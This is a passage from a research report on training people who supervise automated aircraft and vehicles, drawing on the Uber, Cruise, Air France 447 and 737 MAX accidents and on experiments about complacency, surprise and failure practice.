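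Another lesson on hazards would probably have changed little, and closer supervision by the company was more promising. Uber already had a camera pointing at the driver but rarely checked the video unless someone had reported a problem. In the ten months or so to February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule through its checks, retrained nine and dismissed nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed this driver's video, and she had received a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017. If the night of the crash was typical of her driving, a supervisor could have spotted the problem in a few minutes of footage.

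Uber had also removed a second person from the car the previous autumn. Until then, one operator had watched the road while another recorded unusual events on a laptop. A simpler tablet let one person do both jobs, which allowed the company to run more cars but left no colleague who might have objected to the operator's phone use. The NTSB concluded that the change increased the demands on the remaining operator and reduced safety.

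#### What changed afterwards

After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car and installed a camera that chimes when the driver looks away for several seconds and sends the video to a supervisor. It cut the maximum time in the driver's seat from 10 hours per shift to 4, with a break after two. It also introduced annual recertification and at least 30 hours of instruction and evaluation covering distraction, fatigue and emergency manoeuvres. The NTSB thought these measures began to address the problem but did not measure whether they kept people alert. The experiments on inattention discussed later in this report are better evidence on that question.

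The NTSB formally recommended that Uber finish building a safety management system, a company-wide method of finding and controlling risks. It asked Arizona to require test companies to submit a plan for dealing with inattentive operators, and to have experts review each plan before granting a permit. It also asked the federal road safety agency to require safety self-assessments from test companies and to check that they monitor their operators adequately. It did not formally recommend a longer training course for operators.

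Technical backups might have saved the pedestrian too. The Volvo that Uber had modified came with automatic emergency braking, which Uber disabled when its own system was driving. In Volvo's simulations of 20 versions of the pedestrian's movement, the factory system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked ideally, so the real system would probably have done worse.

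### Cruise in San Francisco: remote staff who were too late

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and fled. The collision threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which also struck her. The car stopped, then moved forward again and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with injuries.

According to Cruise, the car pulled forward because it had classified the collision as a side impact rather than a frontal one. CarSifu's *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian* reports that the engineering consultancy Exponent found the software was wrong about where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her, and where the car itself was. Without these errors, the car would have made an emergency stop. Its sensors briefly detected her legs while she was underneath, but the software did not classify or track them, according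 to the passage of the investigation quoted by The Autopian.

#### What the remote assistants saw

Fortune (2024) reports that the internal investigation could not establish exactly what the remote team saw that evening. The investigation does cite an interviewer's notes on two remote assistants, which The Autopian reproduces. According to the notes, one assistant saw the pedestrian "flung onto hood of AV" and could "see and hear the bumps", and the other saw that the car "was already pulling over to the side".

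The two notes are compatible, but neither shows that anyone knew the woman was under the car while there was still time to act. The first suggests that an assistant saw or heard the collision, though possibly too late to stop the car from moving again. The second suggests that another assistant was watching only once the car was moving.

That time was very short in any case, because even at an average of 5 mph, a car covers 20 feet in less than three seconds. An assistant would have had to see the picture, understand it and send a command, with a delay on the link in each direction. The car did not wait for a person to confirm that it was safe to move, and training could not have made up for that. A better design would have kept the car still after any contact with a pedestrian until a person, preferably at the scene, had checked underneath it.

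Training could have mattered more in the minutes and hours afterwards. Some evidence suggests that contractors working as remote assistants knew about the dragging almost immediately, while Cruise's crisis team had to find out for itself. If so, the failure was in escalating what the contractors knew. Remote staff need to practise reporting a serious injury in a few plain words to someone with authority, and companies need to include contractors in the same drills as managers.

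#### How far to trust the investigation

Cruise's investigation is a weaker source than the other three. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its response to the crash. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, points out that the firm's clients included both Cruise and its owner, General Motors, and that its preliminary report barely covered Cruise's dealings with General Motors. The review was still substantial, drawing on interviews with 88 employees and contractors and on more than 200,000 documents, according to *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* (Rogerson, 2024). But its main subject was how Cruise treated regulators and the press, so it is more useful for judging managers than for designing a course for remote assistants.

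Press accounts add to the uncertainty. Luu, who published notes on the investigation, read five news stories about it and concluded that four were probably written by people who had not read the original report.

Officials addressed the company's honesty and powers to intervene rather than staff training. California's DMV withdrew Cruise's driverless permit after alleging that the company had withheld details of the dragging. The California State Assembly attributes a 2024 state law to concerns raised by San Francisco's public safety officials. That law led to the requirement, already described, that remote staff be able to immobilise a car. This ability would help in a similar crash only if the car stayed still long enough for someone to use it.

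### Whether training could have changed the outcomes

The cases differ most in how much time the operator had and whether the operator was paying attention.

| Case | Kind of failure | Time available | Could better training have changed the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air France 447 | Announced, but without its cause | 46 seconds to the long stall warning | Probably, with realistic practice at high altitude |
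| 737 MAX | Silent, with misleading alerts from the same sensor | More than six minutes in the Lion Air crash | Probably, though the software needed fixing first |
| Uber in Tempe | Silent until 0.2 seconds before impact | About 5.6 seconds | Probably not; supervision and a second operator were more promising |
| Cruise in San Francisco | Silent to the car's own software | A few seconds | Not the dragging; possibly what staff did next |

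Training can help most in the first two cases. The pilots were attentive, were trying to save the aircraft and had time to do it, but they lacked practice with the failure as it would appear in flight. This supports using simulator sessions in which one fault sets off several warnings, some of them misleading, and the operator does not know what is coming.

The last two cases show the limits of training. The Tempe driver knew what to do but was not looking, and the Cruise assistants could not have acted in time even if they were looking. Time was also short when a Pony.ai test car crashed in California in October 2021. According to the California State Assembly, a rounding error made the software shut down, and the car hit a street sign within 2.5 seconds. A safety driver with hands near the wheel might have prevented the crash, but a remote driver almost certainly could not have. A company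 should not list an operator as the safeguard against a failure until it has shown that the operator has time to respond.

In three of the cases, the people responsible for the aircraft or car made the same mistake of relying on a human to catch a failure without properly checking whether ordinary operators would. The authorities had assumed that a crew could diagnose lost airspeed, Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond immediately, and Uber had made its driver the main defence in an emergency. The European proposal that manufacturers should record such assumptions would have exposed them, but would not have shown whether they were correct.

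The aviation cases also need some adjusting before they can guide air-taxi training. Airliners carry at least two pilots. On Air France 447 the second pilot noticed the climb and said so, and on the earlier Lion Air flight three people worked on the problem. A lone air-taxi pilot would have to notice and diagnose a problem while flying the aircraft. The pilot would also be flying much lower, so a loss of control over a city might leave only seconds before impact, compared with more than four minutes on Air France 447.

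### The limits of accident evidence

Four cases are too few to estimate how often operators fail or how much a particular kind of training helps. They are also not representative, because investigators open a major inquiry when people are hurt and rarely study trips on which an operator noticed a fault in time to prevent an accident.

Some of these investigations also had evidence from events that ended safely, which partly offsets their focus on accidents. The BEA compared Air France 447 with similar events that ended safely, and the NTSB had the record of the Lion Air crew who landed. Uber's files contain less evidence of this kind. They list 37 other crashes and incidents involving its cars in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018. In one, the safety driver took over to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car. This is recorded as a crash, though the driver may have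 prevented a worse one. Uber's cars had also driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, but the crash report does not record how often a person had to step in to correct a serious error.

Hindsight makes failures look easier to notice than they were. After the Tempe crash, a police officer driving at 5 mph reported seeing a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away, but the officer knew that somebody would be there. That distance is closer to the best possible performance than to what a driver would manage on an ordinary night. The NTSB did not rely on that test alone when it concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to react. Similarly, anyone who reads the Air France timeline already knows that the aircraft is stalling.

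Investigators must also infer what people were thinking. The Air France pilots died, and the recorders did not capture the speed shown on the right-hand display or the exact commands of the guidance bars. The BEA therefore describes the pilot's fear of excessive speed as a possibility. Survivors' accounts are not always reliable. The Tempe driver told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed that she had not touched it.

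Investigators' recommendations are less directly supported by evidence than their findings. Investigators can establish that a pilot never practised a high-altitude stall, but not that the practice would have saved the flight. They also don't test the new courses they recommend, which only a trial comparing trained and untrained operators can do.

The cases are also old by AI standards. Uber's 2018 software could not plan for a person crossing in the middle of a block, and current robotaxis are far more capable. The technical errors are therefore less relevant now, but the human errors are still as relevant as they were. More recent questions, such as why Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses, come up in the records of robotaxis in service.

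Companies could fill the largest gap by recording the faults operators catch. Each entry would need the fault, its first sign, how long the operator took to respond and what would probably have happened otherwise. A safety driver's takeover is easy to log automatically, but a remote assistant's catch is harder to identify because it may consist of declining a suggestion or asking a colleague to look at a picture again. The company would have to ask staff to report these catches and give them time to do so during the shift.

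## Experiments on noticing when automation is wrong

A system that rarely fails gives its supervisor little practice and little reason to stay alert. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described how operators in process plants who monitored a computer could lose their manual skills, as noted earlier for pilots. They could also lose their knowledge of how the plant behaved, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

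She also reported a concern that the first supervisors of automated plants were relying on skills they had learned before automation, which later generations would not have. Today's safety drivers and air-taxi pilots may likewise be relying on skills they learned in ordinary cars and aircraft, while a remote assistant hired in ten years may have hardly driven.

Experience on the job can't fill the gap, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a system makes a dangerous silent error once in 10,000 hours, and a person supervises it for 1,800 hours a year. That person will encounter an error about once every five and a half years, and in any given year about five operators in six will encounter none. If engineers make the system ten times more reliable, the average wait becomes longer than a career. But a company with 500 such operators would see about 90 errors a year at the original rate,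 and could use them for teaching if somebody recorded them.

### Steady automation and missed failures

Bainbridge drew on older studies of vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something rare. Those studies found that even a highly motivated person can pay effective attention for only about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. After the Tempe crash, Uber gave its safety drivers a break every two hours, which is four times that limit.

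*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that automation itself makes people miss failures. Forty people flew a simple computer flight simulation in four 30-minute sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine checked for system malfunctions. The routine missed some, and the participants were supposed to catch those. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

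After about 20 minutes, the people whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching what it missed. For some of them, that reliability was constantly low, so high reliability can't be the whole explanation. People may also stop checking a system because it always behaves the same way.

When participants only had to monitor the automation, they caught failures very efficiently, regardless of how reliable it was. This suggests that companies should be careful about giving a safety driver other jobs, which Uber did when it removed the second person from its cars. An air-taxi pilot will always have other jobs. However, each session lasted only half an hour, so the experiment doesn't show that someone with a single task would stay alert for a whole shift.

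Bainbridge thought it would be a mistake to keep operators alert by making the real system fail more often, because they would stop trusting it. An instructor can vary the reliability of a simulated system without reducing trust in the real one, provided trainees know that the two behave differently.

The more recent simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (2026) found a similar effect in cars. It compared ordinary driving with supervising a car that steers and controls its own speed (Level 2 on the car industry's scale, which differs from EASA's). When supervising, people began to respond to hazards significantly later and came closer to a collision. Most of them had anticipated the same kinds of hazard when they were driving.

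### Drivers who looked at the hazard and still crashed

Some people fail to act even while watching the road, unlike the Uber safety driver, who was looking away. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. Each driver supervised a car that followed another car for 30 minutes without trouble. The car in front then swerved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag, and the automation did not respond. In the two experiments that used reminders and explicit instructions, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it.

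Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, analysed the same 76 drivers in more detail. Sixty had received detailed classroom training and the other 16 written instructions. The researchers had told the drivers to supervise continuously and had given examples of things the car might not handle, including objects in the lane, which was almost exactly the situation they later met.

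The drivers also had just enough time to avoid the object. It came into view about 11 seconds ahead, disappeared behind the leading car, and reappeared about 3 seconds and 60 metres away. At 70 km/h, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs about 53 metres to stop. They could also have steered round the object. Some of those who crashed never put their hands on the wheel. Requiring drivers to hold the wheel did not change how quickly they responded.

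Of the drivers who crashed, 95% said afterwards that they had expected the car to act. Only drivers who reported high trust in the automation crashed. The researchers asked about trust after the event, so some drivers may have reported high trust to explain why they had done nothing. But the video showed that high-trust drivers generally responded later or not at all, which supports their account.

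Every group in the experiments received instructions, so the results can't show whether the classroom training prevented some crashes, but they do show that telling people about a limitation is not enough. Pipkorn and colleagues describe giving drivers information and examples but don't mention any practice at catching the car's mistakes. The drivers may have learned more from watching the car drive faultlessly for half an hour than from the lesson.

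Their behaviour before the hazard also contained warning signs. Of those who crashed, 70% had spent little time looking at the road ahead during the previous half hour. Drivers who responded slowly to reminders were also at higher risk. A company that already films its safety drivers could look for both signs, but it would first need to check how many drivers who don't crash also show them.

### Letting trainees experience failures

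People might learn an automated system's limits by watching it fail. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested this with 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded. The students supervised a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and listed the steps to fix it. The students could check the aid by calling up readings such as tank levels and gas flows.

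The students first spent a four-hour session learning to find and manage faults by hand. On another day they learned to use the aid, and the researchers warned all of them that it could fail. For half the students, the aid caught all ten training faults. For the others, it silently missed two, and the experimenter told them how well they had detected the faults. Everyone then worked for 100 minutes with an aid that handled nine faults correctly before it missed one.

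Eighty percent of the students who had only heard that the aid could fail overlooked that fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses in training. The latter group had also checked more during quiet periods, requesting information about 19 times a minute compared with 14.

This is a large effect for a cheap change to a course, but it did not last beyond the first miss. When the aid missed another fault later in the session, 22% of the untrained group and 18% of the trained group overlooked it. The untrained students had learned about as much from one real failure as the others had from the training. The main benefit of the training was that students learned this first lesson where nobody could get hurt, which matters because the first silent failure in a robotaxi or an air taxi might kill somebody.

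The training also did not reduce a different kind of error. At the end of the session, the aid raised an alarm correctly but named the wrong fault, and 74% of the students carried out the wrong repair, with almost no difference between the groups. Most of them had not checked all the relevant readings, but about a fifth had checked every reading needed to prove the aid wrong and followed it anyway. These students would have needed practice at interpreting the readings as well as a reason to look at them.

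An earlier experiment by the same group, which Bahner and colleagues summarise, found the reverse. Trainees who had experienced wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not monitor more closely when the aid was silent. People seem to learn to distrust the part of a system they have seen fail, so a remote assistant who has practised only with cars that misidentify an obstacle may be no better at spotting a car that fails to request help when it should.

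The exact percentages are uncertain because each group had only 11 or 12 students. The students also took the test on the same day as the training, so the experiment can't show whether the benefit would last through six months of uneventful shifts.

### Teaching people what the system can't do

Trust calibration means matching an operator's trust in a system to what the system can do in a given situation. An operator who trusts the system too much will miss its failures, and one who trusts it too little will keep interrupting it when it is right. Calibration is difficult with learned systems because their behaviour on the road may not reveal how they reached a decision.

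Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, tried to make those reasons visible in a real car. Their planning software scored possible paths and chose the best one. The researchers replaced its final stage with two steps. The first estimated how likely it was that familiar descriptions, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist", applied. The second chose a path using only those estimates, which were shown to the safety driver on a screen.

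On a private track, the car kept braking beside a traffic cone. The driver blamed the cone, but from the screen it appeared that the software had detected a stopped vehicle where there was none. When the team removed the cone, the car still stopped in the same place. Without the screen, the driver might have learned to expect braking near cones and been surprised when the car braked on an empty road.

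The car also stopped safely for a cyclist in every early test, but the screen showed a less than 1% chance that a cyclist was present. The driver noticed and began to engage the automation at lower speeds. The researchers later found that they had not set up the planner to receive information about cyclists. It had been choosing paths that would have hit the cyclist, and a separate emergency system had stopped the car each time. Bainbridge had warned that automation can hide a fault by compensating for it. In these tests, every successful stop would have strengthened the driver's false belief that the planner could detect cyclists.

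The researchers then showed recordings of these events to nine employees of Motional, the self-driving company that took part in the work, and to 30 members of the public. Participants said why they thought the car had acted as it did and predicted what it would do if the scene changed, first without the explanations and then with them. Understanding improved for eight of the nine employees and 27 of the 30 members of the public.

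In another study, 100 people watched recordings from public roads in Las Vegas. The researchers froze each recording and asked what the car had detected, why it was acting that way and what it would do if something changed. For surprising events, people who saw the explanations did better on all three questions than people who saw only data about the car's motion. The gain was 1.29 standard deviations for identifying what the car had detected, but 0.61 for predicting what it would do, which is the skill an operator most needs.

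Nobody in the online studies had to take control, so better answers may not mean faster interventions. The explanations were also often wrong. On average, when the software applied a description in the researchers' own tests, it was correct only 23% of the time. Kenny and colleagues argue that a poorly recognised concept can itself reveal a weakness in the planner, as it did with the cyclist. That is plausible, but an operator would need training to tell a useful warning from a meaningless one. An instructor could use the recordings for this at little cost by playing a clip, asking for an explanation and a prediction, revealing what the software had detected, and asking again.

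More information doesn't always help people catch failures. In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) exposed 48 drivers to six silent failures each in a simulator. Some drivers saw boxes around the objects the car had detected, some saw its planned path, some saw both and some saw neither. In a failure, a pedestrian might have no box, or the planned path might lead into a hazard.

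Drivers were more aware of the situation with the boxes alone than with no display. Showing the planned path, with or without the boxes, increased trust but did not clearly improve awareness. More trust in a failing car is the wrong result for someone whose job is to catch its mistakes.

None of the displays had a significant direct effect on whether drivers took over successfully. But drivers who were more aware succeeded more often, so the boxes may have helped indirectly. The study was also small, with at best a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect of the displays. Darkness and hidden hazards more clearly affected takeovers, making them less likely to succeed. Trainers should therefore include night scenes and pedestrians who step out from behind parked cars.

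Cars that talk to their users may create a new calibration problem. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) raises the possibility that a pleasant conversation after a driving failure could restore people's acceptance of the car before its driving has improved. The spacecraft experiments give some hope that people can judge a system's functions separately, but they tested an alarm and a diagnosis, not conversation. Until somebody tests this directly, companies should judge an operator's trust by what the operator checks and accepts, because a questionnaire may mostly measure how much the operator likes the system.

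### Remote staff who join late

Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might arrive in the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who had to act sooner would have to decide on minimal information, as remote assistants do all day.

Waymo's assistants answer requests instead of watching live feeds. Experts interviewed for *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) described much the same process, and *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (2026) treats continuous remote monitoring as optional while a vehicle stays within its design domain.

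Having somebody watch the whole fleet is one possible solution, but *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (2025) describes it as uncertain whether this gives a person enough awareness to bring a particular vehicle to a safe stop. That caution seems justified, because a supervisor watching hundreds of vehicles on a map might notice that twelve cars have stopped in one district, but could hardly know that one of them has misread a lane closure.

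Researchers have begun to study these conditions in small experiments. *Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of giving directions to automated cars by having 23 people guide them around road works, with up to four requests at once. In *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover* (2025), 15 licensed drivers took over a simulated car through the console of a surgical robot, which limited their view, and some of the automation's alarms were false. Both studies mainly examined equipment and awareness, so they provide little evidence on how to train remote staff.

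The surgical-console study does offer a useful method. Like the Las Vegas study, it measured awareness by freezing the scene and asking questions. A company could do the same at an ordinary workstation. It could open a recorded case partway through, blank the screen after five seconds, and ask the assistant where the nearest pedestrian was and what the car was about to do. It could then compare new and experienced staff, or test whether a ten-second replay of the events before the request improves their answers. The replay might help more than any course, but it would take time that a car stopped in a bad place may not have.

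### Whether training can make people reliable monitors

The main objection to this training is that people are unsuited to the job. A 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found that both experts and novices become complacent and that simple practice does not eliminate complacency. It also concluded that automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated aid's errors, "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Working in a team doesn't remove the problem either.

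Bainbridge argued that if designers use a computer because it can weigh more information than a person, and do it faster, then no person can check its decisions as it makes them. The supervisor can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. She thought designers should use alarms for routine monitoring and make automatic systems fail in obvious ways. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the system.

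Several car researchers have reached similar conclusions. Victor and colleagues argue that automation should either not depend on the driver or make it unmistakable that the driver is in charge. de Winter, at Delft University of Technology, worked on a design that reverses the usual roles, so that a person drives and the automation steps in if an eye-tracking camera detects that the driver is distracted. This design makes sense for private cars but not for robotaxis, which are meant to carry passengers without anyone having to drive.

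There is good evidence that training and attention monitoring can still help. Including two silent misses in training cut the share of students who overlooked the first real one from 80% to 18%. This is consistent with the review, since the training reduced the error but didn't eliminate it. On the test track, reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, which addresses what went wrong in Tempe but didn't help the 21 drivers who watched the object as they hit it. Attention monitoring and failure practice therefore address different problems, and safety drivers probably need both.

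Good design isn't enough either, because a silent failure is one that the alarms have missed. Bainbridge asked who would notice when the alarm system stopped working. A person has to notice such failures, and practice makes that more likely.

If the students' results applied to the imaginary company with 90 silent errors a year, its operators would overlook about 72 without failure practice and 16 with it. That reduction would be well worth the cost of the training, but 16 uncaught dangerous errors a year is far too many if the operator is the only safeguard. The design-first argument is therefore right about what a company may rely on in its safety case, but it is a weak reason to cut training, because operators still face the errors that engineers miss.

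### What simulator studies can't show

Most of these experiments pack into an hour or two more failures than an operator might see in a career.

| Experiment | Participants | Failures each person met in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | 23 engineering students | 3 in 100 minutes |
| Victor and colleagues | 106 drivers | 1, after 30 minutes |
| Wang and colleagues | 48 drivers aged 23 to 42 | 6 in one drive, after 1 in practice |
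| George and colleagues | 24 students and researchers | 8 in about 14 minutes |

In the last and most extreme of these, *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026), volunteers supervised a simulated car as it overtook traffic. The car silently failed to detect a motorcyclist in every automated trial, and each trial lasted about 103 seconds. That is roughly 350,000 times as often as one error in 10,000 hours. The researchers had also warned participants that the car might cause a collision. Frequent failures are reasonable for studying how people experience control, which was the researchers' aim, but the experiment provides little evidence about whether a person would notice the first failure after a year without any.

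Experiments with frequent failures probably overstate how well people would notice them at work, because participants soon learn to expect the next one. Short sessions have the same effect because participants don't have time to become very bored. The test-track experiments are more realistic because they use a real car and a single surprise, but they last only half an hour, which is a small part of a shift.

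On the other hand, volunteers know that a simulated crash won't hurt anyone, so they may take less care than they would with passengers on board. They also lack a professional's training. Many were students or young drivers, and George and colleagues say their narrow sample limits how far the results apply. A working safety driver might do better because of experience or worse because of habit, but these experiments don't show which.

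As Bainbridge pointed out, an instructor can't simulate a fault that nobody has thought of. Instructors can still use failures that the trainee doesn't know about, and teach general strategies such as comparing two independent sources. Testing whether those strategies work on unfamiliar faults requires a kind of failure that never appeared in the course.

Remote centres could collect much better evidence than laboratories have. Their staff already work from screens, so a company could put a recorded case containing a silent error into an assistant's ordinary queue without affecting a real car. If each assistant got one such case a month, it would still be rare enough among thousands of requests to come as a surprise. The results would show how quickly the benefit of a course fades, which would help regulators decide how often to recheck assistants.

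## Experiments on responding to an emergency

An operator who has noticed a failure still has to respond correctly, often within seconds. Pilots usually practise this in drills they know are coming. Simulator experiments suggest that doing well in such a drill does not reliably predict how well someone will handle the same emergency without warning.

### Startle and surprise

Startle is the body's reaction to something sudden and intense, such as a loud bang. *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* (Chen, Landman and colleagues, 2026) describes a reflex that typically occurs within 100 milliseconds. The eyes blink, the shoulders rise, and the elbows and fingers bend, which is unhelpful if the hands are on the controls. If the threat continues, the heart beats faster and attention shifts towards the danger, leaving less capacity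 for deliberate thought.

Surprise is a mismatch between what people expect and what they observe. It can occur without startle, for example when an airspeed reading slowly drifts, and a thunderclap in a forecast storm can startle pilots without surprising them. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *Dealing With Unexpected Events on the Flight Deck*, proposed a model of how startle and surprise affect pilots. In their account, a surprised pilot has the wrong mental picture and must replace it before choosing an action, which takes effort and is harder under stress.

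Chen and colleagues tried to measure the effects of startle and surprise separately. They had 26 professional pilots fly eight short scenarios, including a lightning strike, a blank display and an engine failure. The pilots also listened to spoken numbers and clicked a button once for odd numbers and twice for even ones. Responses were 49 milliseconds slower for each extra point on a five-point startle scale, but surprise had no clear effect of its own.

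The startle effect is small, since even the difference between the lowest and highest startle ratings would add only about 200 milliseconds to response time. Having to control a damaged aircraft seems to matter more. Compared with a normal take-off, the engine failure slowed responses by 257 milliseconds and reduced accuracy by about 25 percentage points, after allowing for startle and surprise. People who talk to an operator during an emergency should therefore keep their messages short and expect to repeat them. The pilots knew they were safe, so startle may have a larger effect in a real emergency.

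### The same emergency with and without warning

*How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) describes an experiment in which Casner, Geven and Williams tested 18 active Boeing 747 pilots in a high-fidelity simulator. All 18 responded correctly to emergencies presented as pilots practise them in training. The researchers then presented the same emergencies in unfamiliar circumstances, and the pilots frequently struggled or made critical errors. In Geven's view, this happened because ordinary drills don't give pilots practice at recognising the different forms an emergency can take.

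The unfamiliar versions may also have been harder to handle. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, avoided this problem by giving 20 airline pilots the same stall twice, once with warning and once without. Half the pilots had the stall without warning first. To produce the stall, the simulator added a tailwind that cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds and trimmed the nose up without the pilots' knowledge.

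To make the surprise convincing, the researchers told the pilots that the stall exercises were over and they would now judge illusions of motion. As the stall began, an experimenter asked each pilot to rate their motion sickness on a scale beside the throttles, so the pilot was looking away from the instruments.

| Measure | Expected stall | Unexpected stall |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to first control response | 2.0 seconds | 4.1 seconds |
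| Disconnected the automatic throttle early | 11 of 20 pilots | 6 of 20 |
| Began by lowering the nose, without large roll or rudder inputs | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Lowered the nose enough, for long enough | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Used the trim to help | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Average height lost | 1,508 feet | 1,693 feet |

Fourteen of the pilots followed the procedure less well when surprised, and none followed it better. All of them had practised stall recoveries earlier in the session, so they had not forgotten what to do. They reported similar anxiety in both versions, which suggests that fear was not the main cause.

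Looking away probably explains part of the two-second delay, though operators get distracted in real life too. It is a less convincing explanation for taking the wrong action first. Every pilot recovered, but while an airliner in cruise has room to lose another 185 feet or so, an air taxi just above the rooftops may not.

*Evaluation of Stall Models for Training*, an FAA publication, reports a similar result. When a stall surprised them, fewer than a quarter of the airline pilots strictly followed the recovery procedure they had been briefed on, and fewer than half kept pushing the nose down until the warning stopped. Examiners who announce the emergency before a check therefore test whether the pilot knows the procedure, which is necessary but much easier than responding to a surprise.

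### Practising without knowing what comes next

The best evidence for a remedy comes from a Dutch simulator experiment with 20 airline pilots. Each flew 14 short practice runs in an unfamiliar light twin-engine aircraft, about 30 minutes in total. The runs included engine and rudder failures, and every run taught pilots to control an aircraft with unequal engine thrust.

An instructor told half the pilots what would fail and how to respond, and these pilots repeated each kind of failure several times before moving to the next. The other half practised in pairs of runs. Before the first run, they knew only that something would go wrong, and the instructor explained the fault before the second. For this group, the researchers mixed the kinds of failure and varied the timing, the wind and which engine failed.

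Everyone then took off from a new airport with one short runway. The right engine gradually lost most of its thrust, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. The hardest part was the landing, which nobody had practised. Below about 80 knots, the controls could no longer counter the stronger engine, so the plane would start to roll if the pilot slowed down and then added power. The pilots had to work out that they needed to land fast or use very little power.

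Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Four of the other eight pilots in the predictable group lost control. Three pilots in that group made the problem worse by adding power when they lost control of the roll.

This is a very large effect for half an hour of practice, but the groups were small and the researchers had moved three pilots between them to balance experience. In another surprise test, the airspeed display gradually began to read too low. Pilots with varied practice identified the fault in an average of 118 seconds and the others in 136, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The training helped pilots apply a principle they had practised to a new problem, but it did not clearly make them better at handling surprises in general.

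A company should therefore build exercises around the principles its operators will need. One such principle for a remote assistant might be to check what is really happening when a lane is reported blocked. The instructor could present a crash, then a street party, then a police cordon, and mix these with ordinary blocked lanes so that the trainee can't guess the answer.

Pilots with varied practice took longer to identify several of the failures during training, so an instructor who judged the two courses by how smoothly the sessions went would probably have chosen the worse one. Companies should compare courses by testing trainees on a new problem at the end, rather than by their scores during training.

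#### Whether familiar drills still have a place

Familiarity with a scenario helps pilots handle it. *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity on pilot trainees* reports that trainees flew better and felt less anxious in single-engine scenarios than in twin-engine ones. The single-engine scenarios included a type of stall that the trainees often practised. The twin-engine scenarios were also more demanding, so familiarity may explain only part of the difference.

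It seems sensible to teach the basic response in a predictable drill first, and to vary the drill once the trainee can respond reliably. The Dutch experiment didn't test this order, and its researchers left open when to introduce variation. Trainees can't drill every possible emergency. Advanced aircraft can be in too many different states for a checklist to cover each one (Hancock, Cruit and colleagues, 2022, *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*), and so can a robotaxi on a busy street.

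#### Letting a failure develop

Some instructors worry that trainees will learn bad habits if an exercise requires them to ignore early warnings. In *Does deliberately going beyond alarms in stall recovery exercises lead to negative training?*, Landman, Mol and colleagues (2023) tested this with 40 airline pilots. Half slowed the aircraft themselves and watched the stall develop before recovering. The other half started from a paused simulation and had to recover as soon as it began to run.

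When a stall later surprised them, the two groups took about the same time to react (2.4 and 2.5 seconds). Those who had watched stalls develop felt more time pressure. They also pushed the nose down somewhat less violently and were slightly better at telling real stalls from false ones, but neither of these two differences was statistically clear. The researchers concluded that seeing the whole progression has positive effects. The evidence for a benefit is weak, but the experiment offers some reassurance that the method doesn't slow pilots down. This is useful for silent failures, which an operator can learn to recognise only by watching the early stages.

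### Teaching operators to pause

Another approach is to teach a short routine for regaining composure. Landman, van Middelaar and colleagues (2020), in *The Effectiveness of a Mnemonic-Type Startle and Surprise Management Procedure for Pilots*, taught one called COOL to 12 airline pilots:

1. Calm down: take a deep breath, sit upright and relax the shoulders and hands.
2. Observe: call out the basic instrument readings and what the aircraft is doing.
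3. Outline: say what the problem might be.
4. Lead: make a plan and carry it out.

Another 12 pilots flew the same practice scenarios without learning the routine. All 24 then faced four surprises: uneven flaps, cargo sliding towards the tail, a false stall warning and a faulty airspeed reading. The researchers scored whether pilots took the immediate actions needed to keep flying safely, identified the problem, and made good decisions afterwards.

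Pilots who had learned COOL met 60% of the criteria for good decisions, compared with 34% for the others. For example, more of them climbed higher after the cargo moved, to leave room for another loss of control. But they were no better at identifying the problem, and they met only 55% of the criteria for immediate control of the aircraft, compared with 78% for the others.

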